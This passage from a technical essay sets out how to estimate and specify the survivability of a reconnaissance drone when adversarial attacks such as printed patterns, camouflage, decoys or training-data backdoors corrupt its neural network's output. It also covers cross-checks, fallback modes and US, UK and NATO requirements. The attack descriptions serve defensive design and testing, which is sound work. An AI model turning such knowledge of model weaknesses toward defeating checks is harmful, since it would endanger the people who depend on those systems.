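Once a hostile act has made the network's output wrong or missing, whether the mission fails depends on the rest of the drone. The flight controller may act on the error at once, or another part may catch it and do the network's job another way. P_K|H is the probability that the mission fails, given that a hostile act has made the output wrong or missing.

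To estimate an aircraft's vulnerability to a missile, analysts work out which parts the fragments reach and which of those parts the aircraft can't do without. For an AI component, only the second step is needed, because the hit has already happened at a known place, the component's output. Guzie (2000) argues in *Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, that one method can cover both physical damage and countermeasures such as jamming, because both take away functions that components exist to perform. He calls a temporary loss of function a "soft kill", which is closer to a hit on an AI component than to a kill of the platform.

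### Critical functions and critical parts

The analyst first specifies the type of kill and lists the functions that the platform needs to avoid it. For an attrition kill, the list covers lift, thrust and control. For a mission kill, the list also covers whatever the task requires, and changes during the flight. An attack aircraft needs its weapon delivery system to complete its attack run, but not while cruising.

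The next step is a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list every way each part can fail and what each failure does to its subsystem and to the whole platform. They ignore the cause at this stage. A companion table, the damage mode and effects analysis, adds the failures that a hostile act could produce. Barnett recommends finding the system effect that corresponds to each cyber effect and quantifying it like any other failure.

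A sensor or a model can fail in only a few basic ways. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Research on Damage Analysis of Key Parts of UAV Flight Control System*, describe a faulty sensor's reading as *k* times the true value plus *d*. A healthy sensor has *k* = 1 and *d* = 0, and a disconnected one has *k* = 0 and *d* = 0. A constant *d* is a fixed offset, and a changing *d* is a drift. The scheme also works for the position output of the example drone's network, but not for its vehicle reports, which can be missing, omit a vehicle or include a false one.

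For the drone without any check or fallback mode, the analysis gives this table:

| Function | If the output is missing | If the output is wrong | Mission kill from this alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the air | No effect, because the flight controller uses the inertial sensors | Little effect, unless a false position leads the drone into a hillside | Rarely |
| Reach the road | Drone has no position to steer by | Drone searches the wrong ground | Yes |
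| Recognise vehicles | Report is empty | Report omits real vehicles or adds false ones | Yes |
| Deliver the report | Report lacks a location | Report gives a wrong location | Usually |
| Fly home | Drone may not get back | Drone may not get back | Only if it still carries the report |

A critical component is non-redundant if its loss alone causes the kill, and redundant if another part has to fail as well. Survivability engineers draw this as a kill tree, with non-redundant parts one above another on the trunk and redundant parts side by side. An attack causes a kill only if it cuts through the trunk. Losing the only pilot does this, but if the aircraft can fly on one of its two engines, both must be lost. The example drone's camera, preprocessing and network are in series, and the network supplies both the position and the vehicle reports, so one hit can remove both functions.

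A fault tree works down from the unwanted event, here "no usable report", to its possible causes. The arithmetic is the same as for an attack tree. For example, two independent backups that each fail 10 per cent of the time will fail together 1 per cent of the time.

FMEA starts from a failed part, so it can miss errors that combine while every part is within tolerance, a weakness that matters for learned models. Suppose the network's position and the stored map are each 30 metres off in the same direction, and each is within its own tolerance. The drone could photograph the wrong side of a wood. In the Naval Postgraduate School dissertation *Finding and Fixing Fragility in Machine Learning*, Jatho (2023) observes that fragility arises when engineers combine models into systems. Jatho applies System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety method that connects high-level goals such as safety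 to individual design decisions. The method helps to find such combinations of errors, but it doesn't supply their probabilities.

### How far a wrong output travels

Tracing an error shows where it can spread, but not how often it does. The best measurements of how often errors spread come from self-driving cars, and these are partly simulated.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed stop signs with attack patterns from earlier research. They filmed the signs on an approach from 45 metres to 4 and measured how often four detectors recognised them. They then fed the detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71 per cent against its detector, but the car never ran a stop sign under any of the five attacks, in ten runs at each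 of three speeds.

The usual explanation, that the tracker absorbed the errors, is correct but incomplete. The tracker keeps a record of an object for a while after the detector loses it, so a few detections are enough to make the car brake. But the 71 per cent figure exaggerates the contrast. It matches the average miss rate over nine distance bands, and by that measure the detector missed an unaltered sign 66 per cent of the time, because it recognised nothing beyond 20 metres. The attack added only about five percentage points. Most of the misses during the attack would therefore not count as hits, since no hostile act caused them.

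The simulation may also have made the tracker look more reliable than it is. It dropped detections at random, at the rate measured for each distance. With a 60 per cent miss rate, ten misses in a row have a probability of only 0.6 per cent. In a real approach, misses in neighbouring frames aren't independent, so long gaps are more likely. Thirty runs without a violation are also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 10 per cent.

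Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole car, including its braking distance, and the violation rate rose by around 70 per cent (presumably percentage points, since the earlier attacks had caused no violations). The same kind of car can therefore have a P_K|H near zero against one attack and perhaps 0.7 against another. This makes it risky to combine figures from different studies, because an analyst who multiplies the P_H of a crude attack by the P_K|H of a sophisticated one gets the risk from an attack that may not exist.

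Errors can also do more harm than their size suggests. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes a search for perception errors that make a simulated car's planner fail. The search found errors that looked benign on common perception metrics. Such an error might shift a parked car's detected position by half a metre, which would barely change a detector's average score but would matter if that half metre were in the lane ahead. A component's score is therefore a poor guide to P_K|H and can make it look either too high or too low. There is also little theory to use instead. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes a lack of research into why some attacks on a model never cause system failures.

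### The example drone's vulnerability

Assume, for illustration, that half of all hits on the unprotected drone cause a mission kill. The other half are harmless for various reasons. The error may come after the drone has sent its report, for example, or the network may overlook two vehicles in a column of thirty. P_K|H is then 0.5. With the drone's P_H of 0.06,

P_K = 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03, and P_S = 0.97

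Over 20 independent missions, the chance of no mission kill is 0.97 to the twentieth power, or about 54 per cent. This is the chance that this threat stops none of the 20 reports from arriving in usable form. It differs from the chance that the drone survives, because a drone can suffer a mission kill and fly again the next day.

Suppose the drone also has a cross-check and a fallback mode. Comparing the network's position with the inertial one can catch only a false position, so the drone also needs a check on its vehicle reports. A simple program looks for movement between successive camera frames and raises a warning when something is moving on a road that the network reports as empty. Together, the two comparisons catch 80 per cent of hits. When they catch one, the drone enters its fallback mode, in which it steers by the inertial position and brings its photographs home for a person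 to examine. The fallback fails 10 per cent of the time, for instance because the photographs arrive too late.

There are now two ways to lose the mission. The check can miss the hit, and the error then kills the mission half the time, or the check can catch the hit and the fallback can fail:

P_K|H = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18

If the check catches a share *c* of hits, the same sum gives P_K|H = 0.5 − 0.4*c*. Even a perfect check would leave P_K|H at 0.1, because the platform still depends on the fallback after every caught hit.

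### One attack that defeats two protections

The figure of 0.18 assumes that the check works as well during an attack on the network as it did when engineers measured it. If the same attack also defeats half of the checks that would have worked, the share of hits caught drops from 80 to 40 per cent:

P_K|H = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34

| Design | Vulnerability | P_K | No mission kill in 20 missions |
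|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.50 | 0.030 | 54% |
| Check and fallback, with the check unaffected by the attack | 0.18 | 0.011 | 80% |
| Check and fallback, with half of the working checks defeated | 0.34 | 0.020 | 66% |

This is a common-cause failure, and it removes half of the benefit even though every part works as designed. It could happen to the drone in at least two plausible ways. If the drone has stored a false satellite position, the inertial estimate and the network's search of the stored images both start from the same wrong place. The two positions may then agree closely, so the comparison raises no alarm. The movement check also uses the same camera as the network, so a camouflage net over a stationary column would defeat both.

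Multiplying the miss rates of two checks underestimates how many errors both will miss if some attacks defeat both. Two independent checks that each miss 20 per cent of errors would together miss 4 per cent. If one attack in ten defeats both, and they miss errors from the other attacks independently at 20 per cent each, together they miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 13.6 per cent, more than three times as many. Attacks that defeat both checks account for 10 of those 13.6 percentage points, so a better estimate of either check's own miss rate would hardly help.

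Bryant warns that a single cyber attack could disable every copy of a component. He would ideally use different hardware and software for each copy, but thinks this would cost too much in most cases. Running several software versions as virtual machines on one computer is cheaper, but it leaves a shared weakness in the hypervisor, the program that manages them. Different software may not be enough for learned models, because two networks trained on the same pictures can make the same mistakes. This is one reason why an attack designed for one network can also work on another.

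Redundancy can also protect against missed objects without protecting against false ones. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) examines cars that share what they detect, with one car sending false data. When each car sent finished detections for the receiver to merge, inserting a nonexistent object succeeded almost every time, but removing a real object was hard as long as one car sending true data could detect it.

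The merging rule explains the difference. Suppose a drone has two detectors, an attack fools each one independently with probability 0.3, and the drone reports anything either detector sees. An attack that hides a vehicle has to fool both detectors, which happens with probability 0.09. An attack that adds a false vehicle has to fool at least one, which happens with probability 0.51. If the drone reported only what both detectors see, the two probabilities would swap. An analyst therefore needs separate values of P_K|H for missed and false vehicles.

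### Whether recovery comes in time

A hit leads to a kill only if the platform does something it can't undo before it recovers. In symbols, recovery succeeds if

t_detect + t_switch < t_act

Here t_detect is the time to notice the error, t_switch is the time to restore a usable output or enter the fallback mode, and t_act is the time from the first wrong output to the irreversible step. An error that ends by itself within t_act also does no lasting harm.

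The stop-sign tests show how short the interval can be in which an attack affects the outcome. At 30 miles per hour, the simulated car covered about 13 metres a second and needed around 15 metres to brake. One attack cut the detection rate from 80 to 38 per cent at distances of 20 to 25 metres, but left it at 90 per cent between 15 and 20 metres. Its effect was strongest roughly half a second too early, so the tracker was already tracking the sign before the car had to brake.

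Slower platforms have more time, but how much depends on the phase of the mission. Suppose the example drone flies at 20 metres a second and spends one minute over its stretch of road, and reloading the software takes 90 seconds. A reload on the way there causes only a short delay, but a reload over the road takes up the entire observation, and the drone has to fly the route again if it has the fuel.

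Reloading the software also works against only some attacks. It removes malicious code, whether the crew loads the full software or, as Bryant suggests, a basic version that can at least get the aircraft home. It does not help against a printed pattern on a vehicle, because the restored network will make the same mistake when the pattern appears again. Nor does it remove a backdoor that came from the training data, unless the backup model was trained on different data.

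A fallback mode may also work only for a limited time. From a height of 120 metres, a camera that points straight down with a 60-degree view covers about 70 metres on either side of the drone. If the inertial position drifts sideways by half a metre a second, the road leaves the picture after a little over two minutes. The drone's 10 per cent failure rate is therefore an average over missions. The rate would be much lower for a hit near the road than for one ten minutes before the drone reaches it.

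### The operator as a check

Designers often count on a person to catch what the software misses. For the estimate, that person is one more check, with a miss rate and a response time. The share of hits that the operator catches is

*a* × (1 − *m*) × *t*

where *a* is the probability that the operator is connected and watching, *m* the probability of missing the error, and *t* the probability of acting soon enough after noticing it. With illustrative values of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the operator catches 38 per cent of hits. Anyone who looked only at the miss rate of 30 per cent would expect 70.

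In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) conclude that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective because they lose track of which mode the system is in, come to depend on it, tire of watching for rare events and alarms, and lose skills they no longer practise. They consider these problems manageable but give no general value for the miss rate, *m*. A general value would probably be of little use, since *m* depends on the crew, the display and the length of the shift.

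The miss rate also depends on how well the component normally works. An operator who has watched a network give correct answers for 200 hours has little reason to doubt the next answer, so improving the network can increase *m*. Operators' expectations also make *m* difficult to measure fairly, because an operator who knows that an attack is coming in the next twenty minutes will pay closer attention than one on an ordinary night.

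Even an attentive operator may misread the cause of a failure. Bryant asks how a pilot would know that a cyber attack had happened, since systems often fail without one. If the system gives a wrong position, the operator may assume it is a routine glitch, restart the software and carry on.

Attention helps little when the operator has too little time to respond. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made a car with automated lane centring leave its lane before the driver could react. In that case *t* is close to zero, and even a fully alert driver would hardly reduce P_K|H.

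For the example drone, *a* is zero in flight because the enemy has already jammed the link. The fallback mode brings the photographs home so that a person can examine them after landing. That person would probably not be fooled by a printed pattern but might well accept a decoy as real. The operator's miss rate is therefore specific to the attack, like the rest of P_K|H. Some common causes can also make both the network and an operator who sees only the camera's picture fail.

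### Silent and obvious failures

The 80 per cent catch rate is probably an average of two very different rates, a higher one for missing outputs and a lower one for plausible wrong outputs, which are harder to notice.

Suppose that half of the drone's hits produce a missing output, which the check always catches, and half produce a plausible wrong output, which it catches 60 per cent of the time. The average catch rate is still 80 per cent, but P_K|H is 0.10 for missing outputs and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26 for wrong ones. Against an enemy who can cause only plausible wrong outputs, the drone's vulnerability is therefore 0.26 rather than the average of 0.18. If engineers measured the catch rate mostly by unplugging parts, which produces missing outputs, the vulnerability estimate will be too low.

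A silent failure can also have worse consequences than an obvious one. If no report arrives, the commander knows that the road is unobserved and can send another drone. If the drone wrongly reports with high confidence that the road is empty, the commander may send soldiers down it. Both failures are mission kills and count the same in P_K. Bryant uses a finer measure, expected mission loss, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the share of mission capability lost, so a 10 per cent chance of losing half the capability counts as 5 per cent. This accounts for partial losses but not for the added harm of a false report, which can leave the commander worse off than if the drone had never flown.

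Obvious failures can also be dangerous, because they trigger software that rarely runs. *Avis* (2021) reports a study of bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source drone autopilots. Sensor bugs made up 20 per cent of the reported bugs but 40 per cent of those that caused a crash. At the time, the autopilots' developers ran small isolated tests on the code that handles sensor failures, but did not check it comprehensively in varied environments. The failure rate of a fallback mode may therefore be unknown, even if the mode has worked in every demonstration.

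In the same study, 68 per cent of the bugs were semantic, and 90 per cent of those often showed no symptoms. They included gradual drift and errors that took the drone to the wrong place. If a reconnaissance drone goes to the wrong place and nobody notices the error, the result is a mission kill. *Avis* describes these bugs as resolved without serious consequences, which is fair if only crashes count as serious.

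### Evidence and simulation

For physical damage, analysts can study wreckage collected over decades. According to the magazine Aerospace America, fuel tanks make up more than 75 per cent of an aircraft's vulnerable area, and reviews of combat data attribute more than half of losses to fires and explosions. US teams still train to assess battle damage and write reports that are used in such analyses.

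Nothing comparable appears to have been published for AI components, partly because hits on them leave so little evidence. An aircraft that returns with a hole in its wing shows that it survived a hit. A drone that recovers from a wrong position may leave no trace unless it stores its raw data, so the hits it survives go uncounted and the estimate of P_K|H is too high. Silent kills also go uncounted, which lowers the estimate, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

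Analysts therefore rely heavily on expert judgement and simulation. In Bryant's simulation of his imaginary combat drone, the drones struck an average of 4.4 out of 5 targets without a cyber attack and 2.5 with one. Losses rose from 10 drones to 42 over 50 runs. The simulator decided at random whether each attack succeeded, using the two-step estimate with its mean of 37.4 per cent. Even if every successful attack had prevented every strike, attacks would have had to succeed in 43 per cent of runs to lower the average from 4.4 to 2.5. Chance could explain the difference between 43 and 37.4 per cent, so the results imply that a successful attack ended practically the whole mission. That may be realistic, but it may simply reflect what the modellers assumed a successful attack would do. Bryant describes many cyber simulation tools as immature and unvalidated, and says that results are very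 sensitive to the scenario.

Connecting real hardware to the simulation removes some of the assumptions. Li and colleagues modelled a small tube-launched drone of a type that can carry out reconnaissance and strikes, connected a real flight computer and attitude sensor to the simulation, and injected faults such as false satellite positions, weak signals and sensor drift. This is close to what the example drone needs, although their drone has no learned model. They compared the simulation with a real flight under normal conditions, at 150 metres and 45 metres a second, and the curves matched well. That match is little evidence of how accurately the simulation reproduces a drone receiving false data.

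Work on AI-enabled military systems is at an early stage. SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2026), a summary of research for the Pentagon, covers the period between a drop in an AI system's performance and the re-engineering of a solution. It finds that academic literature and defence guidance largely fail to address this period. The project proposes testing how well a system detects and responds to its own degradation, and whether its operators are ready. In a simulated minefield, the project's new strategy encountered fewer mines than a degraded model did. A degraded model is a fairly weak baseline, and the summary gives no probability of losing the mission.

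Kroll and Berzins argue that data-driven systems necessarily perform worse in real use than in tests, because no data set covers every situation they could meet. If that applies to the example drone's cross-check, an engineer should expect at most 80 per cent from it. At 70 per cent, P_K|H would be 0.22 instead of 0.18, before allowing for any attack that also defeats the check.

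## Turning the estimates into design requirements

Whether a vulnerability of 0.16, 0.18 or 0.22 is good enough depends on how many lost reports the mission can tolerate. Engineers therefore set requirements by dividing the tolerable losses into limits for the parts of the design.

Suppose the drone's owner wants P_S to be at least 0.99 against attacks on the AI component (illustrative, like all the drone's numbers). P_K may then be at most 0.01, or one mission in a hundred. With a P_H of 0.06,

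P_K|H ≤ 0.01 / 0.06 ≈ 0.167

An engineer might round this down and set the requirement at 0.16. The drone's vulnerability is 0.5 − 0.4*c*, where *c* is the share of hits that its cross-check catches, so the cross-check must catch at least 85 per cent of hits to meet the requirement.

| Design | Susceptibility | Vulnerability | P_K | P_K at most 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check catches 80% of hits | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.0108 | No |
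| Check catches 85% of hits | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.0096 | Yes |
| Check catches 80%, susceptibility halved | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.0054 | Yes |
| No check, susceptibility halved | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.0150 | No |

Halving P_H, perhaps by retraining the network, raises the limit on P_K|H to 0.333, which the 80 per cent check meets easily. Improving the fallback mode so that it fails after 7.5 per cent of caught hits instead of 10 would also work, since the 80 per cent check would then give a vulnerability of 0.16. The owner's requirement should therefore limit mission kills and let the designer choose how to meet that limit.

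The requirement "P_S shall be at least 0.99" also needs to specify whether it assumes an active attack, because that can determine whether it is achievable. A P_H of 0.06 includes an even chance that the enemy has no usable attack or isn't active. If the owner wants 0.99 on missions where the enemy is certainly using printed patterns, P_H is 0.12 and the limit on P_K|H falls to 0.083. No cross-check could meet that limit, because the fallback fails after 10 per cent of caught hits.

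A limit on average losses doesn't limit how many happen at once. Pitcher and Andress (2021) warn in *Cyber Survivability for Future and Legacy DoD Weapon Systems*, a US Joint Staff briefing, that one cyber "bullet" can cause mission kills in every similarly configured system, so buying more systems doesn't increase assurance. The same problem applies to drones that share a network. If 20 of them fly each day, a P_K of 0.01 allows either one lost mission every five days or the loss of all 20 missions on one day in a hundred. An owner who can't accept losing all 20 in a day needs a separate limit on simultaneous losses.

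### The parts of a testable requirement

A weak requirement might read: "The drone shall be robust to adversarial attack." A supplier could claim to meet it by showing that the network tolerates a little random noise, and the buyer would have no grounds to object. A testable requirement has seven parts, each of which closes a loophole.

| Part | For the example drone | What a supplier could do without it |
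|---|---|---|
| Function | Deliver a usable report on a stretch of road, without a radio link or satellite navigation | Test only how well the network labels still images |
| Threat and the enemy's knowledge | Patterns, paint, nets and decoys from an enemy who has a copy of the network | Use only attacks built on an unrelated model |
| Operating conditions | Daylight, at heights of 40 to 120 metres | Fly so high that the camera can't resolve a pattern |
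| Measure | Share of hits that lead to a mission kill | Report the detector's average confidence |
| Threshold | At most 16 per cent | Call any result acceptable |
| Confidence level | 90 per cent | Stop after three lucky flights |
| Means of verification | Flight trials against a red team that the buyer appoints | Rely on its own simulation |

The repaired requirement puts these parts together:

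> While the drone observes an assigned stretch of road in daylight, at a height of 40 to 120 metres and without a radio link or satellite navigation, no more than 16 per cent of hits on its AI component shall lead to a mission kill. A hit is a hostile act that makes the reported position wrong by more than 50 metres for more than 10 seconds, or that makes the vehicle report omit or invent a group of five or more vehicles. The limit applies separately to printed patterns, repainting, camouflage nets and decoys, and separately to missing and wrong outputs. The enemy is assumed to have a copy of the network. The contractor shall demonstrate compliance with 90 per cent confidence in flight trials against a red team that the buyer appoints.

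The word "separately" makes this much stricter than a limit on the average. If the check catches every missing output but only 70 per cent of plausible wrong ones, and the two are equally common, it catches 85 per cent on average and the average vulnerability is 0.16. The vulnerability for wrong outputs alone is 0.22, and an enemy who can cause only wrong outputs would push P_K above 0.01.

The definition of a hit also has to stay fixed, because a contractor could otherwise lower P_K|H by counting more harmless errors as hits. If a stricter tolerance raised P_H from 0.06 to 0.08 without changing the number of mission kills, P_K|H would fall from 0.18 to 0.135. The drone would then appear to meet the requirement, although its risk of a mission kill would be the same as before.

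The confidence level affects the design as well as the trial. A drone whose true vulnerability is exactly 0.16 would usually fail a trial that demands 90 per cent confidence, because about half of all trials would give a worse result than the true value. The designer therefore has to aim for a check that catches more than 85 per cent of hits. The requirement must also limit false alarms, because a check could catch every hit by rejecting every output.

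### From the platform to the supplier

The owner's limit on P_K has to be broken down into separate limits for the organisations that build the parts. Holding the network's supplier to a P_H of 0.06 would make little sense, because the supplier can't control whether the enemy is active, finds the drone or reaches the road in time. Those three steps have a combined probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. The supplier influences the last two steps, which are whether a false input survives the camera and filters and whether it then causes an output error. Their combined probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

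| Organisation | Limit |
|---|---|
| Supplier of the AI component | At most 25% of delivered false inputs cause a hit |
| Maker of the cross-check | The check catches at least 85% of hits |
| Maker of the fallback mode | The fallback fails after at most 10% of caught hits |
| Owner, through route planning | The enemy finds the drone or predicts its route on at most 60% of missions when active |

The owner also keeps the risk that the enemy is more active, or better at delivering false inputs, than the estimate assumed.

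If every organisation just meets its limit, P_K is 0.24 × 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.0096, which leaves almost no margin. If 28 per cent of delivered inputs caused hits and the check caught 83 per cent of them, P_K would be 0.0114, even though those two figures miss their limits by only three percentage points and one percentage point. A prudent owner would set the individual limits a little tighter than the arithmetic requires.

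The maker of the cross-check can't test it without examples of the network's wrong outputs, which the network's supplier may regard as commercially sensitive, so the contract has to settle who provides them. The contract should also give testers at least as much access as the requirement assumes the enemy has. If the requirement assumes the enemy has captured a copy of the network, testers need the weights and the preprocessing code. Testers who can only send it images and read its outputs could miss attacks that such an enemy could design. A supplier who refuses to release the weights could let the testers work on its premises.

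Data rights determine what the owner can do after delivery. The owner needs the right to modify the model so that it can retrain the network when the enemy changes its camouflage, or a contract that requires the supplier to do so by a deadline. The owner also needs the right to keep the drone's raw recordings and share them with another contractor. Without these rights, the original supplier could set the price and speed of every response to a new attack. Broader rights will probably raise the purchase price, so the owner should ask for only those that the expected updates and tests require.

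Ordinary commercial terms may not fit this work. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* uses a fictional case to show how a supplier's limits on use can conflict with operational need and fast procurement. For the drone, the parties should check before signing that the supplier's terms allow both military reconnaissance and deliberate attacks on the model during tests.

Defence Online (2025) recommends a business continuity clause, fail-safes within the AI system, regular audits, and evidence of security standards and disaster recovery plans. It also recommends that the contract require a way for humans to override incorrect decisions. This is sensible for many systems, but the example drone loses contact with its operator when the enemy jams its link. A contract that required an override at all times would force the designer to restore the link or abandon the mission. It is more realistic to require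 the fallback mode, in which the drone brings its photographs home for a person to examine.

### Model updates and retesting

A test result applies to one version of the model, one camera and one set of conditions. The contract should therefore list the changes that trigger a new test.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the network | It may have become weaker against older patterns | All listed attacks on a bench, with a sample in flight |
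| The drone gets a new camera, lens or image size | A pattern covers a different number of pixels | Outdoor attacks at several heights |
| The maker changes the cross-check or fallback | Vulnerability may change even if susceptibility doesn't | Recovery from wrong and missing outputs |
| The owner plans flights in snow or at a new height | The requirement didn't cover these conditions | The whole requirement in the new conditions |
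| The enemy captures a drone or adopts a new method | The assumed knowledge or list of threats is out of date | First revise the requirement, then repeat the affected tests |

Without the last trigger, a drone could keep passing tests against attacks the enemy no longer uses. *Principles into Practice*, a set of discussion cards created with the British defence laboratory Dstl, likewise calls regular testing under updated conditions and adversarial scenarios essential.

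Retesting everything after every update would delay a defence that the drone may need within days. A short bench test before each release, with full trials after larger changes, is a reasonable compromise, although the bench test may miss a problem. In the United States, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a legislative proposal, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses and a framework for deploying models rapidly. Incident reports could trigger retests, but faster deployment would leave less time to run them.

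Pitcher and Andress suggest buying hardware that can support later software, but at first paying only for software that meets the minimum requirement. Their example is a car whose sensors could support collision avoidance but whose software initially only warns of a collision. A drone with spare computing capacity could likewise run a second network later. The owner has to balance that option against power and weight, which are tightly limited on a small drone.

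### American requirements and their current status

The US military has long treated survivability as a key performance parameter, a requirement that a programme considers essential to the system's purpose. According to the older guidance *Survivability and Susceptibility*, the survivability parameter was mandatory for crewed systems and "may be applicable" to uncrewed ones, so it might never have applied to the example drone. The parameter covered both susceptibility and vulnerability. Speed and countermeasures were to make hostile fire less likely to reach the system, while armour and redundant parts were to limit the effect of a hit. According to NDIA's *Path Towards Cyber Resilient and Secure Systems*, the Pentagon broadened it into a System Survivability parameter in February 2015.

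That year, the Deputy Secretary of Defense also asked the Joint Staff to write a separate cybersecurity parameter. Testers had been finding the same "dirty dozen" weaknesses in almost every system, often too late to fix cheaply. Instead of writing a separate parameter, the Joint Staff added a Cyber Survivability Endorsement to the existing one, so that programme managers could weigh cyber protection against cost, schedule and other functions. After publishing the first guide to the endorsement in January 2017, the staff reviewed over 340 requirements documents for more than 200 systems, according to its *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide*.

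*DoD's Cyber Survivability Endorsement* (Pitcher, 2023) sets out the method. Analysts score the type of mission, the enemy's capability, the system's dependence on digital technology and the impact of a compromise. They combine the scores into a risk category from 0 to 5, which guides their choice among ten survivability attributes. Six of these are for preventing an attack, two for limiting its effects, one for recovering afterwards and one for adapting to new threats. Under a 2021 proposal, a category 3 system would be expected to need five to seven attributes and a category 5 system nine or ten.

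Each attribute comes with template contract wording, and the sponsor fills in the numbers. One clause requires the system to report a loss of function within a set number of seconds or minutes. Others require minimum functions during an attack and recovery to a "known good configuration" within a set number of hours. For the drone, the reporting time should be based on the interval between the first wrong output and the first irreversible step. These clauses are testable, but they specify times and levels of function rather than P_H or P_K|H.

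The endorsement fits learned models less well. The 2021 proposal put AI that responds automatically in the highest tier of digital dependence, alongside systems that probably can't function without a fast network. The example drone qualifies for that tier because no human can take control of it, but its connectivity would place it near the bottom, with systems that work for long periods without a network. One suggested method sets the category by the highest of the four scores. If the other three were 3, the drone could fall into category 3 or 5, depending on which tier analysts chose.

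The model wording also focuses on changes to code. It calls for the system to report signs such as altered configurations, slowed processing or lost functions. A printed pattern that hides a column of vehicles may cause none of these, so the drone could satisfy the clause and still deliver a false report. A detector's confidence can fall gradually depending on distance, light and the design of the pattern, so Pitcher's claim that cyber effects are "0 or 1" and don't degrade continuously doesn't hold for detectors. In 2023, the Joint Staff still listed agreed wording for AI as future work.

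The endorsement was mandatory only for requirements that passed through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the Pentagon's joint requirements process. On 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy ordered the Pentagon to abolish JCIDS within 120 days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* reports that the order let the individual services set requirements again after 22 years. The joint council of vice chiefs would instead rank "Key Operational Problems" each year. *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base* (2025) describes the memoranda on acquisition and joint requirements that Hegseth issued that November.

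It is unclear how far the survivability parameter and the endorsement still bind new programmes, so an engineer has to check the rules of the service buying the platform. The model wording is still useful either way, because a buyer can put it in a contract without a joint mandate. Several services had also adopted it voluntarily. The Air Force, for example, published an engineering guide aligned with the endorsement in 2023, and naval aviation adopted the same guide.

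Congress has started to regulate the security of military AI directly. The defence policy law for the 2026 fiscal year, enacted on 18 December 2025, requires a security framework for AI and machine learning. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, says the framework must weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits. In *CMMC for AI*, the lawyer Matthew Ferraro calls the framework an important first and says it covers the cybersecurity and physical security of AI that the Pentagon acquires.

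A companion provision requires a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026. According to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, the policy's subjects include security throughout a system's life and protection against threats specific to AI. Congress also required a report on threats and security measures by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. Such rules could reduce P_H by making models harder to steal or corrupt. A limit on P_K|H is still needed, since a securely built network can make a mistake that the platform has to survive.

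### British and NATO counterparts

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is the first part of Joint Service Publication 936, Britain's directive specifically for military AI. According to *Implementing dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, an AI system must perform reliably within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. Projects must include AI risks in their safety cases and address adversarial threats in the design. Suppliers must show that they are competent and document where their data came from.

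The operational design domain serves the same purpose as the operating conditions in the drone's requirement. Later guidance for industry also calls for a system card, a record of a system's risks and environment. Burges Salmon interprets this to mean that suppliers need evidence about the whole system as well as about the model's performance.

The British approach covers learned models more directly than the American endorsement does, but it stresses evidence and continuing review. A project still has to decide what failure rate it will accept. The directive also appears to be difficult to put into practice. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews its requirements, focusing on the practical challenges.

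NATO's counterpart is even more general. In 2021, the alliance adopted six principles for the responsible use of military AI, including reliability. A principle can oblige members to test a system, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable number of mission kills for a drone maker to design to. A working group at the European Defence Agency, a European Union body, deals with the technical problem more closely. The agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* treats adversarial attacks as a serious danger in military applications and says that engineers need to understand a model's weaknesses to assess its robustness.

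### The dispute over numerical thresholds

Specialists disagree about how far requirements should be quantified. Barnett, who wants cyber threats quantified as other weapons are, argues that requirements have to be measurable and testable, and objects to treating lists of security controls as requirements. The US catalogue has around 800 such controls. The Joint Staff's specialists found 239 of them potentially applicable to weapon systems, including 55 that needed interpretation.

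Pitcher argues that a system's survivability depends on which risks remain in its critical functions, so a system that complies with 90 per cent of its controls may be no more survivable than one that complies with 70 per cent. Checking only that a system has a required design feature can mislead in the same way. A drone with a cross-check that catches only 10 per cent of hits has the feature, but its vulnerability is 0.46.

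The main objection to numerical thresholds is that they are as uncertain as the estimates behind them. If the drone's P_H could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.12, the limit on P_K|H ranges from 0.5 down to 0.083. The drone needs no cross-check to meet a limit of 0.5, but even a perfect cross-check isn't enough to meet 0.083. A single threshold of 0.16 therefore looks far more certain than the estimates justify.

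Barnett's side can reasonably reply that a contract threshold can be useful without being a perfect forecast, because it still lets a buyer reject a poor design and compare two better ones. The owner can revise it when the estimate of P_H changes. But the contractor also learns from the threshold exactly which attacks affect payment, and could meet the limit by training the network on the test patterns without improving its resistance to anything else. The buyer can reduce this problem by specifying the types of attack in the contract and keeping the particular patterns secret.

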